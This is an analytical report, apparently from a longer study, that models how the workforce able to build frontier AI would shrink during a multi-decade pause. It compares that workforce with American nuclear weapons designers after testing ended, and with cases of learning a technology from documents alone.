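The count of people still in computing shows most clearly why a constant rate fails. It shrinks by an average of 7.4 percent a year in the first decade, 6.6 percent in the second, 8.9 percent in the third, 14.5 percent in the fourth and 18.8 percent in the fifth. The Bureau's 6.5 percent is therefore a decent approximation for the first twenty years but much too low after thirty. The column counts anyone with a computing job, so these people are not practising frontier work.

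The survival figures look reasonable but may be slightly too high. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh and Bosley, 2025) puts the chance that a 20-year-old American worker dies before normal retirement age at 16 percent for men and 10 percent for women. The official life table for 2023 would give about 23 and 14 percent by age 67. The workers' death rates are therefore about 70 percent of the official ones, whereas the model uses 50 percent. Frontier builders would probably outlive the average worker, so a figure between 50 and 70 percent is plausible.

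Maleh and Bosley also expect 24 percent of these young workers to become disabled before retirement age. The model has no separate allowance for disability, but its retired group includes people too ill to work, and 53 percent of living builders are in that group by age 67. Desk workers are also less likely than labourers to lose their jobs through injury.

A more serious weakness is that the model multiplies the shares together as if they were independent. Wealthy veterans may be both more likely to retire early and less willing to come back. Thousands of people might also turn down the same offer for the same reason if the public still regarded frontier AI as a threat to humanity when the pause ended.

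The table leaves out retired builders who would return. After forty years, about 3,000 retired builders would be alive, and if one in ten of them came back, the recallable count would rise from 480 to nearly 800. After fifty years, the same share would add about 280 people to the recallable count of 100, but most of those returning would be around 80 or older.

### Adding newcomers

In a second version of the model, $E$ people aged 27 join each year and learn the work on permitted training runs. They die and retire like everyone else, and 5 percent of the rest leave each year. After $t$ years the number of newcomers still in practice is

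$$E\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}0.95^{s}\,S(s)\,R(s)$$

where $s$ is the number of years since a person joined. Ten newcomers a year would give about 80 people after ten years, 150 after thirty and just over 160 after fifty. The simpler formula $E/a$ gave 200 because it included no separate losses from death or retirement. Keeping 200 people in practice indefinitely would take 12 or 13 newcomers a year.

Adding even ten new builders a year would bring the skill-weighted total to about 550 after thirty years and 190 after fifty, compared with 400 and 26 without them. This total does not discount the new builders for forgetting, because they never stop practising.

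The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs below the frontier, so newcomers would practise only on smaller models. If that made each of them half as useful, a government would have to recruit twice as many. Recruiting 25 people a year for fifty years would cost little compared with enforcing the pause.

### How long until too few remain

With a constant attrition rate, a short formula gives the pause length at which a restart runs out of people. Let $M$ be the minimum team, $a$ the attrition rate and $f$ the share of the remaining builders whom a project could recruit. The project has just enough people when

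$$fN(1-a)^t = M$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(fN/M)}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = -\ln(1-a)$$

At an annual loss of 6.5 percent, $\lambda$ is 0.0672. With 5,000 builders and a minimum team of 200, a project that could recruit everyone would have enough people for about 48 years. If it could recruit only one in ten, it would have enough for about 14 years. A negative answer means that there were too few people from the start, as with a pool of 1,000 if one in ten would join and the project needs 200.

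Because the formula depends on the ratio $fN/M$, doubling the pool, doubling the share who would return, or halving the minimum team would each add $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about ten years. Large errors in these starting numbers therefore change the result less than one might expect. The result is more sensitive to the attrition rate. At 1.5 percent a year, the 48 years would become 213, although every builder would have died more than a century before then.

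The age-based model gives shorter limits than the formula. For a fair comparison, these figures count only people still in computing as able to return to frontier AI work, because the formula also assumes that people who leave computing never come back.

| Starting pool and share recruited | Constant 6.5% | Corrected for age |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, all return | 48 years | 36 years |
| 5,000, one in ten returns | 14 years | 12 years |
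| 10,000, all return | 58 years | 40 years |
| 10,000, one in ten returns | 24 years | 22 years |

Age makes little difference to the short limits, because few people would have retired by then, but it cuts twelve years from the longest limit for the original pool. Age also makes a bigger pool less useful for a very long pause. Doubling the pool adds only four years when everyone returns, because the extra builders would reach their late sixties at the same time as the others.

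The limits become longer after counting people who return from other careers, and shorter after accounting for forgetting. The next table shows the limits for each of the three estimates of the minimum team, using the middle assumptions about returns and forgetting.

| People who count towards the team | At least 200 | At least 50 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recallable builders | 45 years | over 50 | over 50 |
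| Skill-weighted count | 37 years | 46 years | just over 50 |
| Recallable veterans only | 20 years | 35 years | 41 years |

The skill-weighted count is probably the fairest of the three, but it overstates what a team of former beginners could do, because four people who each remember a quarter of the job may all remember the same quarter. For a project that needed 200 people with real judgement, the bottom row is a closer estimate, and the project would run short of them after about twenty years.

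All these limits apply to a restart that could recruit worldwide. A restart that could draw on only a fifth of the pool, roughly the Chinese share, would have a skill-weighted count below 200 within ten years and below 50 after about 35 years.

### Which assumptions matter most

With the middle assumptions, the skill-weighted count would fall below 200 after 37 years. The next table shows how changing each assumption on its own would affect that figure.

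| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Limit in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unretired builders who return | one in ten | all | under 10 to 41 |
| Starting pool | 1,000 | 15,000 | 19 to 44 |
| Minimum team | 200 | 20 | 37 to just over 50 |
| Judgement kept by less experienced builders | a tenth | two thirds | 30 to 43 |
| Median age at the start | 42 | 32 | 30 to 40 |
| Retirement | five years earlier | five years later | 32 to 41 |
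| Death rates | official | half the official | 36 to 37 |
| Losses from computing | half in two years, then 8% a year | a tenth in two years, then 3% a year | 36 to 37 |

The order depends partly on the range given to each assumption, but the top and bottom of the list are unlikely to change places. Willingness to return comes first because nobody has measured it and it applies to every builder. If only one builder in ten came back, forgetting alone would push the skill-weighted count below 200 during the first decade.

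The size of the pool matters less than the range of estimates suggests. The low estimate includes only the 1,000 most valuable people, so the calculation assumes that all 500 veterans are among them. Without that assumption, the count would fall below 200 within ten years. The high estimate was an upper bound on the pool, so 44 years is probably too high.

Better data on age would improve the estimate somewhat. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records and found a median age of 37 in industry and 42 in universities. The model's pool has a median of about 35. Raising it to 37 would shorten the limit by about two years, and raising it to 42 would shorten it by seven. The industry figure is more relevant, though it covers anyone who publishes mainly on AI. The median had been falling,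 from 39 at the start of the century.

Career change comes last, although it causes the most departures in the first decades. It has little effect in the model because half the people who leave computing would return if asked. If only one in ten would return, the limit would drop from 37 years to 28, and the speed of career change would matter much more, with a limit of 33 years if departures were slow and 20 if they were fast. A government that wanted to keep a restart possible could therefore let builders take any jobs they liked, provided it stayed on good terms with them.

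Using the official death rates in full would bring the limit forward by only one year, because most builders would have retired before many of them died.

### If a few mentors would be enough

We have assumed so far that everyone on the minimum team worked in the field before the pause. But a project might start with a few veterans who train the rest. In that case, a shortage of veterans would delay a restart but not prevent it.

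A study of submarine designers gives some idea of the delay. In 2007 the United States Navy faced a gap of perhaps six to eight years between designing one class of nuclear submarine and the next. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the workforce at the two shipyards that do most of the design. For each quarter, the model compared the work due with the number of staff and their age and experience. In the model, new recruits worked more slowly than experienced designers, and mentoring them slowed the experienced designers too.

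RAND found that if one of the yards, Electric Boat, let its designers go and rehired later, it would add about three years to a design that normally takes fifteen. Keeping 800 more people than the yard had work for would avoid the delay and cost about 10 percent less overall. At the other yard, Newport News, the cheapest choice was to keep 1,050 people, which would save 36 percent.

These results come from a model that relies on data from the shipyards, which had an obvious interest in keeping their staff. The gap was also short enough that most of the designers could still have been found, and the yards would have kept some of them busy supporting existing submarines. After thirty years of a full AI pause, there would be fewer mentors, and they would be badly out of practice. The delay would presumably be longer than three years, but RAND's model can't be used to estimate how much longer.

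A rough calculation shows how quickly a few mentors could rebuild a team. Suppose that $m$ veterans each train $j$ newcomers over a period of $\tau$ years, and that the newcomers then become mentors too. The team grows by a factor of $1+j$ in each round, so reaching $M$ people takes

$$T = \tau\left\lceil\frac{\ln(M/m)}{\ln(1+j)}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. If each mentor trains three people in two years, ten veterans become 40, then 160, then 640, and pass 200 within six years. Fifty veterans would reach 200 in two years and three veterans would need eight. Even a very small group could therefore restart the field within a decade, provided that it had chips to practise on and that its pupils learned the work properly the first time. A mistake by one of the first mentors would spread to everyone they taught.

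On the middle assumptions, the number of recallable veterans would fall below 200 after about 20 years and below ten after about 45. If only ten mentors were needed instead of 200, the limit would therefore be about 25 years longer.

Ten mentors might not know enough between them, however. If each veteran knows just one of the six jobs that need experience, and all six are equally common, the chance that $m$ veterans cover every job is

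$$\sum_{j=0}^{6}(-1)^j\binom{6}{j}\left(1-\frac{j}{6}\right)^m$$

For ten veterans, the chance is only 27 percent. For twenty, it rises to 85 percent, and that many veterans would remain until about year 41. People who had led a whole project would know several of the jobs, which would improve the odds a good deal, but they are few and would tend to be among the first to retire.

Retired veterans could fill some of the gaps, since teaching is less tiring than running a project. After fifty years, about 230 of the original 500 veterans would still be alive, nearly all of them in their eighties or nineties. If one in twenty could still teach, there would be 11 or 12 mentors, compared with the three unretired and willing veterans in the model. A government that kept a register of former builders should record which job each had done, so that it could ask the last few people who knew about hardware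 failures to train a successor while they still could.

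## What happened to nuclear weapons designers after testing stopped

American nuclear weapons designers have lived through something close to a pause since the United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. They have kept their jobs, their computers and a stockpile to look after, but they have had no direct way to find out whether a new design would work. The government has spent more than thirty years trying to replace the people who remember testing, and it counted them several times as they retired.

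### The argument that weapons could be uninvented

Three years after the last test, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons (reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). Tacit knowledge, unlike written knowledge, survives only if people practise it and pass it on. If weapons design depends on tacit knowledge and everyone stops designing weapons for long enough (they suggest two generations), the remaining documents and weapons would not be enough to make new ones, and a country would have to reinvent much of the work.

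The argument depends on how much designers know but have never written down. To find out, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, mostly between 1989 and 1991. The interviews covered only unclassified subjects.

The designers used large computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave, but didn't fully trust them. One said the programs explained 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Now and then a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore had to sense when to believe a program. The interviewees called this sense judgement, and several described it as an art. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't.

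Designers took years to develop judgement. A physicist who already knew the relevant science needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers worked beside senior designers and took their simulation results to people who had seen many tests. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test.

Tests provided a check on the computer programs, since designers would not use a new one until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests. Tests also provided a check on the designers, who could not easily explain away a weapon that had failed in front of their colleagues.

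In an earlier break, the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Older interviewees remembered that staff came to trust the programs more as the break went on, particularly after some senior people had left. But when testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile.

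The designers themselves expected this to happen again. In 1993, Los Alamos, the older of the two American design laboratories, brought together 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. They worried more that too many people would be willing to vouch for untested weapons than that too few would. One suggested that if the laboratories couldn't test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the record of the meeting shows no dissent.

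Some historical evidence also supports the argument. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join wartime Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Soviet scientists later had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still had to redo so much work that MacKenzie and Spinardi consider it closer to reinvention than copying.

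Livermore, the second American design laboratory, is a more doubtful example. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a weapon, and its first three tests were disappointments. However, Livermore had chosen not to copy the older laboratory, so ambition may explain its failures as much as inexperience does. The first tests by other countries are evidence on the other side, since they all seem to have worked although most of their designers had little contact with anyone experienced.

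### How far the argument goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that their interviewees had reasons to exaggerate. Many of them were fighting a test ban, and the claim that only test-experienced people can judge a weapon is a very convenient one for people with test experience. They had also spent their careers on sophisticated designs with little margin for error, while a simpler weapon would forgive more mistakes. But government auditors with no such stake took a similar view of the years before 1992. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) describes confidence in the stockpile in that period as relying heavily on the expert judgement of designers with significant test experience. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, investigates federal programs for Congress.)

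MacKenzie and Spinardi also give three reasons why a lost skill would be easier to recover than it was to develop:

- People would know that the task was possible, and roughly which approaches had worked.
- They could bring experience from related work, such as civilian nuclear power.
- They might manage with something much cruder than the weapons of existing arsenals, a possibility that the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which novices worked from public information, also raised.

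They therefore conclude only that losing tacit knowledge would slow down anyone who tried to rebuild an arsenal, perhaps enough for other countries to notice in time, but would not stop them for good. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

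The first reason applies especially to AI. The people who trained the first large language models did not know whether making them larger would keep improving them. A team that restarted in 2056 would know that it did, and which broad methods produced the models of 2026. It could skip the years that pioneers spent on ideas that failed, but it would still have to diagnose problems in its own training runs.

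### How fast the experienced designers left

Three sources give rough counts of American weapons designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi got theirs from their interviewees. Fialka reported a figure in the Wall Street Journal in 2000, in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*. *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* (Brannen, 2012) gives a figure from Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the weapons.

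| Date | People counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| About 1976 | Experienced designers, at their peak | 80 |
| Late 1980s | Experienced designers | 50 to 70 |
| 2000 | People with both design know-how and test experience | about 50 |
| 2012 | Government nuclear scientists with test experience | low to mid teens |
| About 2017 | The same group, as forecast in 2012 | 0 |

If the number fell from 50 to about 14 in the twelve years to 2012, attrition was about 10 percent a year. That may be too high, because the earlier count seems to include some people who had already retired, while the later one covers only those still working. Even so, it is close to the rate in the age-based model of AI builders at a similar age. Half of the test-experienced designers at Los Alamos were in their mid-fifties in 2000. AI builders would reach that age about twenty years into a pause, and the model projects that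 the number still in computing would fall by 8.9 percent a year over the following decade.

The weapons laboratories lost their experienced people sooner than the AI field would in a pause, mainly because they were older when the work stopped. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), which Congress set up, found that more than 60 percent of the designers at the two laboratories were between 50 and 65. Across the whole weapons workforce, over 34 percent of scientists, engineers and technicians were over 50, compared with slightly over 20 percent of scientists and engineers nationally.

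The laboratories had made this worse after the Cold War by cutting back on hiring and offering older staff money to retire early. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. A laboratory that does this for long enough has few mid-career staff, and it can't fill the gap by hiring 45-year-olds with fifteen years of test experience if no one that age has it.

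The problem remained in 2005, when GAO reported that about 37 percent of workers with critical skills at the eight weapons sites were at or near retirement age. These workers included engineers and technicians as well as designers.

### Training successors without tests

In October 1996, while some veteran designers still remained, Los Alamos started a course called TITANS to train new ones. As Fialka described it, about a dozen people entered the three-year course every two years, each with a security clearance and a doctorate in physics or a related science. If all of them finished and a tenth of the trained designers left each year, this intake of six a year would, in theory, eventually sustain about 60 designers, roughly as many as in the late 1980s.

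One of the star lecturers was John Richter, a retired 67-year-old who had designed 42 tested devices. He had learned by trial and error in tests, and he thought he had sometimes learned more from the failures. He was also writing one of the course's basic textbooks. His students had to work out why his changes to old designs had worked and express the reasons as equations that others could use. Richter doubted that a computer program could ever hold all the secrets.

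The archives had gaps that only people like Richter could fill. Donald McCoy, who ran the laboratory's simulation program, told Fialka that in the testing years designers had made many changes under deadline pressure without recording them or updating the drawings. One of the students, 33-year-old Charles Nakhleh, made a point of getting to know the older designers because they often remembered these changes. A student who started twenty years later would have had to rely on whatever Nakhleh and his classmates wrote down.

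The commission saw two weaknesses in this kind of training. Experienced staff might be too few, or too busy, to mentor everyone once hiring picked up. The laboratories also could no longer use a successful nuclear test to confirm that a designer had learned the job, and in 1999 TITANS had no substitute. Nobody had yet critically assessed the course or decided how to measure its success.

It also recommended a small paid reserve of people with key skills who had left the program, modelled on military reserves. It had found no plans for recalling trained people who were still working elsewhere, even those who had only moved to another job at the same site. This is surprising because the program had a fixed list of cleared employees and an obvious interest in keeping track of them. Former AI builders would be spread over many companies and countries, so a register of them would take more work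 and would probably need to be started early.

The laboratories also struggled to keep new recruits. GAO noted in 2012 that some critical skills take at least three years of secure work to develop. According to Exchange Monitor (2024), the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, said people there were still leaving disproportionately after three to seven years. Those are the years when a new designer would start to become useful.

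### Whether the successors are as good

The laboratories have replaced the people they lost. Ambrose reported in 2024 that all three had added thousands of staff in recent years, and that Los Alamos alone hired 2,500 in 2023. Most of the new staff are not designers, but young scientists did not shun the work as a dying field, as some had feared in the 1990s. Gusterson, who began studying Livermore in 1987, explains part of the recovery in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It*. The government built new experimental facilities and supercomputers to make up for the lost tests, and these helped the laboratories recruit and train successors.

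The laboratories also believe that the successors can do the job. George Miller, a Livermore designer who later directed the laboratory, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the United States has kept confidence in its weapons since 1992 without a nuclear explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed him in 1990. Designers who work this way for thirty years will develop a judgement of their own. They learn from smaller experiments and from colleagues' criticism which simulations to distrust, and much of what they learn is presumably as hard to write down as the older skill was.

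This is a serious reply to the idea of accidental uninvention, because it means a profession can keep producing tacit knowledge after its central activity stops. But the new knowledge is about maintaining old weapons, which the commission regarded as a different job that requires a deeper understanding of ageing materials. The same people may not be able to design a new weapon successfully. The ability to run a test seems to have lapsed too, since the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) urges the government to restore its readiness to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years. Miller also had an interest in defending his laboratory's work.

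Rising confidence doesn't show that the successors are reliable, since confidence also rose during the testing break that began in 1958. Gusterson points out that the reliability of the weapons still depends on expert judgement. The simulations are far better than they were in 1958, and the laboratories know about the mistake they made then. The successors are therefore probably much more reliable than their predecessors were in 1961, but nobody can measure how much more without a test.

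The effort to recover old knowledge continues. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to capturing and sharing what its people know. That May, Exchange Monitor (2026) quoted Livermore's director, Kim Budil, as saying that designers were reading old "build books" because no digital record existed of how an earlier generation had made certain parts.

### Comparing the designers with AI builders

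The two workforces are closer in size than they look. The 50 to 80 designers were the people who could take responsibility for a whole weapon, so their closest counterparts in AI are the roughly 150 people David Luan would trust to run a frontier project. The wider groups are also comparable in size. The commission sent its survey to 10,700 people connected with the weapons program, and the middle estimate of frontier builders is 5,000. In both fields, the headcount of the wider group could stay high for years while the much smaller number of people with full experience fell.

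Secrecy made it harder to replace the designers. Recruits needed American citizenship and high-level clearances, although more than 40 percent of graduate students in some relevant subjects came from abroad. While waiting for clearance, some new staff spent long periods on work unrelated to the job they had accepted. Recruits also couldn't learn weapons design at a university. An AI student in 2026 can read a great deal about how to train a model and can practise at home on a small one. If governments classified those methods during a pause, the field would lose most of this advantage.

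Practice is much quicker in AI. Richter's 42 tests took him a whole career, and each took months to prepare. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips could finish a training run at the limit for unapproved work in about a week, so a small team could complete more runs in a year than Richter did tests in his life. A small training run also involves real data and real bugs, whereas a simulated explosion is only as accurate as the program behind it. But AI builders can't learn from small runs how a model thousands of times larger will behave. On that question, they would be in much the same position under a pause as weapons designers were after 1992.

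AI builders also get better feedback. A nuclear test shows clearly whether a design worked, but it destroys the nearest instruments almost at once, and several theories might explain the result. An engineer can stop a training run, go back to a saved copy, change one thing and try again. Hugging Face found its seed bug through a comparison of this kind. With such quick feedback, a newcomer to AI might need less than the five to ten years that a weapons designer took to learn the job, as long as the rules allowed her to train models. Faster learning would shorten the time needed to rebuild the workforce after a pause. The earlier estimate that ten veterans could build a team of 200 within six years was based on two years for each round of training newcomers. With five years for each round, as in weapons design, they would need 15 years.

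The comparison is least favourable to AI on state funding. The program that replaced testing was planned on a budget of around $4.5 billion a year for ten years, which covered computers and laboratories as well as staff. That is three times the cost of paying 5,000 AI builders $300,000 each a year. The government spent the money to keep its designers skilled. A government that had banned frontier AI might welcome the loss of skill, or might pay builders to do other work, as foreign governments did with Soviet weapons scientists.

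Money was not enough at first, even for the weapons laboratories. The commission met more than a thousand of their workers and reported that many doubted the country's long-term commitment to the work, even though the president had called it a supreme national interest. It also found that the image of a "sunset industry" was hurting recruitment. A ban with no end date would put off young AI engineers even more.

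## Whether newcomers could learn from the written record

The weapons laboratories still had veterans to teach their recruits. A long enough pause could leave the AI field with none, and a restart team of able physicists, mathematicians and programmers would then have to learn from papers, code, training logs and manuals. Two well-known cases of people working from documents seem to give conflicting evidence about whether that is possible. Laser builders in the early 1970s failed, while a few young physicists at an American weapons laboratory apparently succeeded in designing an atomic bomb.

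### Lasers built from articles

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from one laboratory to another. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran it in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

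In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories. Plenty of written material already existed, but nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from it alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve links he traced between laboratories, four involved somebody moving for a long period.

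In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out. The laser had a heavy capacitor, and people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was too long, so the laser didn't work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wires are, and people didn't yet understand that the length mattered.

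Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory described the shape of its electrodes with equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such precision impossible, and Collins thinks it could have saved perhaps six months by talking to its neighbours. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

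Collins also heard of two attempts to learn to build the laser from a person who "had all the particulars" from reading but had never built one, and both failed. After a long pause, a professor who had studied frontier training for decades without ever doing it would be in much the same position.

Collins's laser study is weaker evidence against learning from documents than it first appears. The British physicists could phone someone who had a working laser, so they had little reason to struggle with the articles for years. Some authors also deliberately withheld details. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins says he chose a new, experimental field partly because it suited his argument. He also says that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the laser without reading anything, and two European laboratories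 were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

### A bomb designed from public sources

The Nth Country Experiment began at Livermore in the spring of 1964 to test whether a country with modest resources could design a credible nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the surviving records.

Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

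The work took about three person-years, spread over about three years instead of the planned one. The physicists chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, and thought they could have finished the easier one much sooner. They did not learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran designer there, then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

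However, the physicists produced only a design. As the blog post *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out, making the materials and parts and assembling them would have been far harder. Collins's laser builders might also have passed a test that required only a drawing. The physicists thought their design was credible without a nuclear test, but that a more advanced type of weapon would need one.

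The physicists were also unusually able and well supported. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, where they could use the library and noted possible leaks of secret information. Censors have removed most of the official critique of their design, but the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the pair's confidence.

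The two cases suggest that able people can make a lot of progress by reading but may get stuck when they try to make the technology work. AI has an advantage here because its written record includes programs that can be run. A circuit diagram can leave out the length of a wire, but a training program can't leave out how it sets the random seed, because the computer has to get a seed from somewhere. A newcomer who ran the original program would reproduce thousands of such choices without knowing which ones mattered. But they would need both the program and a computer that can still run it.

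### How often people can reproduce AI research

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes the largest test of learning from AI papers alone. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, writing his own programs without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his programs confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims.

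| Papers | Attempted | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| All | 255 | 162 |
| Authors answered his questions | 26 | 22 |
| Authors did not answer | 24 | 1 |
| About deep learning | 28 | 27 |
| Needed a graphics chip | 29 | 24 |
| Needed a cluster of computers | 10 | 0 |

Raff wrote to the authors about 50 papers, presumably in most cases because he was stuck. Their replies seem to have made a large difference, but the table may exaggerate it. Authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. He succeeded with 139 of the other 205 papers, or 68 percent. So reading was usually enough, but when it wasn't, he rarely succeeded without help from somebody who had done the work, and almost nobody like that would be left after a fifty-year pause.

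The ten failures at the bottom of the table are the most worrying for a frontier project, because those papers needed a cluster and frontier training always needs a large one. Raff had access to clusters but could not reproduce any of the ten. If they had been as easy to reproduce as the rest, the chance of all ten failing would have been about 1 in 24,000. He suspects that the papers omitted details of how the computers worked together, or that the software for clusters was less mature. He thinks shared tools such as PyTorch, which make graphics chips easy to use, helped him with other papers. Much of what a newcomer needs to know may survive in tools like these.

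The main weakness of Raff's study is that he made all the attempts himself. He also chose papers that interested him, and some described well-known methods that lecture notes also explained. His four main reasons for failure were unclear wording, missing steps, mathematics that the authors left for the reader to work out, and small settings that mattered a lot.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes a harder test. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning tried to reproduce four recent conference papers without the authors' code. Three people attempted each paper, and the best of them continued after the first week. On the three papers with enough data, the best attempts earned 41.4 percent of the available marks after 48 hours of work. The participants could use AI assistants and had written clarifications from the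 papers' authors, so they had more help than a restart team might.

But 48 hours is a short time to reproduce a paper. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff reported that 90 of his successful reproductions took a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8, although he did not work on them continuously. The slowest paper in his original study took four and a half years.

More recent studies have tested AI agents, which also do better with a fuller record. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41 percent of papers whose authors had released code, data and weights, but 12 percent of those whose authors had released no code. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents scored 54.5 percent on hard tasks when given a structured record, compared with 46.0 percent when given the paper and its code.

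### What the record contains

Researchers have recently begun to publish less of their code. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) checked the papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share with public code had risen for several years but fell at all five conferences in 2025, and at two of them it had been falling since 2023. In the authors' experience, researchers commonly say that they had no time to tidy the code, that the person who wrote it has left, or that their company won't release it. Companies may have legal or security concerns, or may want to slow their competitors down.

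The missing code matters because page limits keep many details out of the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues also find that code often does something different from what the paper describes. Companies often release the finished weights and a program to run them instead of the training code. These reveal very little about the training data or method, so a restart team could use such a model without learning how to make another.

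The fullest open releases are much better. The K2 team published its logs, intermediate copies of its model and an account of its rollbacks, and Hugging Face described its seed bug. A newcomer may learn more from these accounts of failure than from a report of a smooth run. DeepSeek, for instance, wrote that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 without a single rollback, so a reader can't learn from that run when to roll back or how far.

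Intermediate copies would also let newcomers check their work. A team could load the copy from step 100,000, train it for another thousand steps and compare the loss with the old log. A gap would show something was wrong with the team's computers or code. The check would not identify the fault and would miss any that left the loss looking normal, so the team should also test the model against the next saved copy. Beginners with the right saved copies could have caught Hugging Face's seed bug this way.

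The leading American companies publish far less about their best models, and they keep most of their training code, data, logs and records of failed experiments private. Their internal records must also include years of messages in which engineers argued about what had gone wrong, and these may be the closest thing to a written record of the engineers' judgement. A government could order companies to preserve all this material before their staff left. But it would also be the best manual available to a country that wanted to break the pause, so officials would have to guard it closely or accept that a restart would begin with fewer records.

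Public code is easier to preserve. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often researchers acknowledged building on somebody else's code, and found that a fifth of the acknowledged collections received 81.5 percent of the acknowledgements. Saving that fifth would therefore preserve most of what people reuse.

### How DeepSeek's researchers learned

DeepSeek may be the best recent example of people reaching the frontier without having worked at the companies that led it. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of researchers credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they knew, 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. The Hoover Institution's 2026 update, which covers seven papers, put the figure at 145 of 271, or 53.5 percent.

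More than half of the team never left China, but they may have learned to build frontier models from colleagues who had. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who worked on all five of the early papers the Key Team. Half of the 28 with known affiliations had spent time abroad, eight of them in the United States. By the 2026 count, only ten of the 31 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

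DeepSeek's authors had also evidently done a lot of research, even if they had never trained a frontier model. The typical author had 24 publications and 249 citations, while the people credited on OpenAI's o1 model had a median of 338 citations but fewer publications. The Key Team's median was 501 citations. These counts date from February 2025, however, so they include citations to DeepSeek's own early papers.

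The career data may also contain errors. Zegart and Johnston took the data from a public database of research papers, which links DeepSeek's researchers to a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and several drug makers. Some of these affiliations probably belong to other scientists with the same names. If so, the database would overstate the researchers' foreign experience and publication records, and DeepSeek's success would be stronger evidence that people can learn without veterans.

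Most of the foreign experience was also poorly suited to learning frontier work directly. Of the 49 authors with American affiliations, 31 had them for only a year. The 65 American institutions listed are mainly universities and hospitals, and they include Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. An internship that led to no paper would be missing from the database, but few of these people seem to have learned to train frontier models in the United States. They probably brought home research skills and knowledge of the field more than experience with large training runs.

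DeepSeek's team therefore probably learned much of the work from publications and from building the three generations of large models that the company released in 2024. Of the 197 people credited on DeepSeek-V3, 30 worked only on labelling data and 17 only on business and compliance, which leaves about 150 researchers and engineers. The upper estimate of the minimum team, 200 experienced people, is therefore probably too high.

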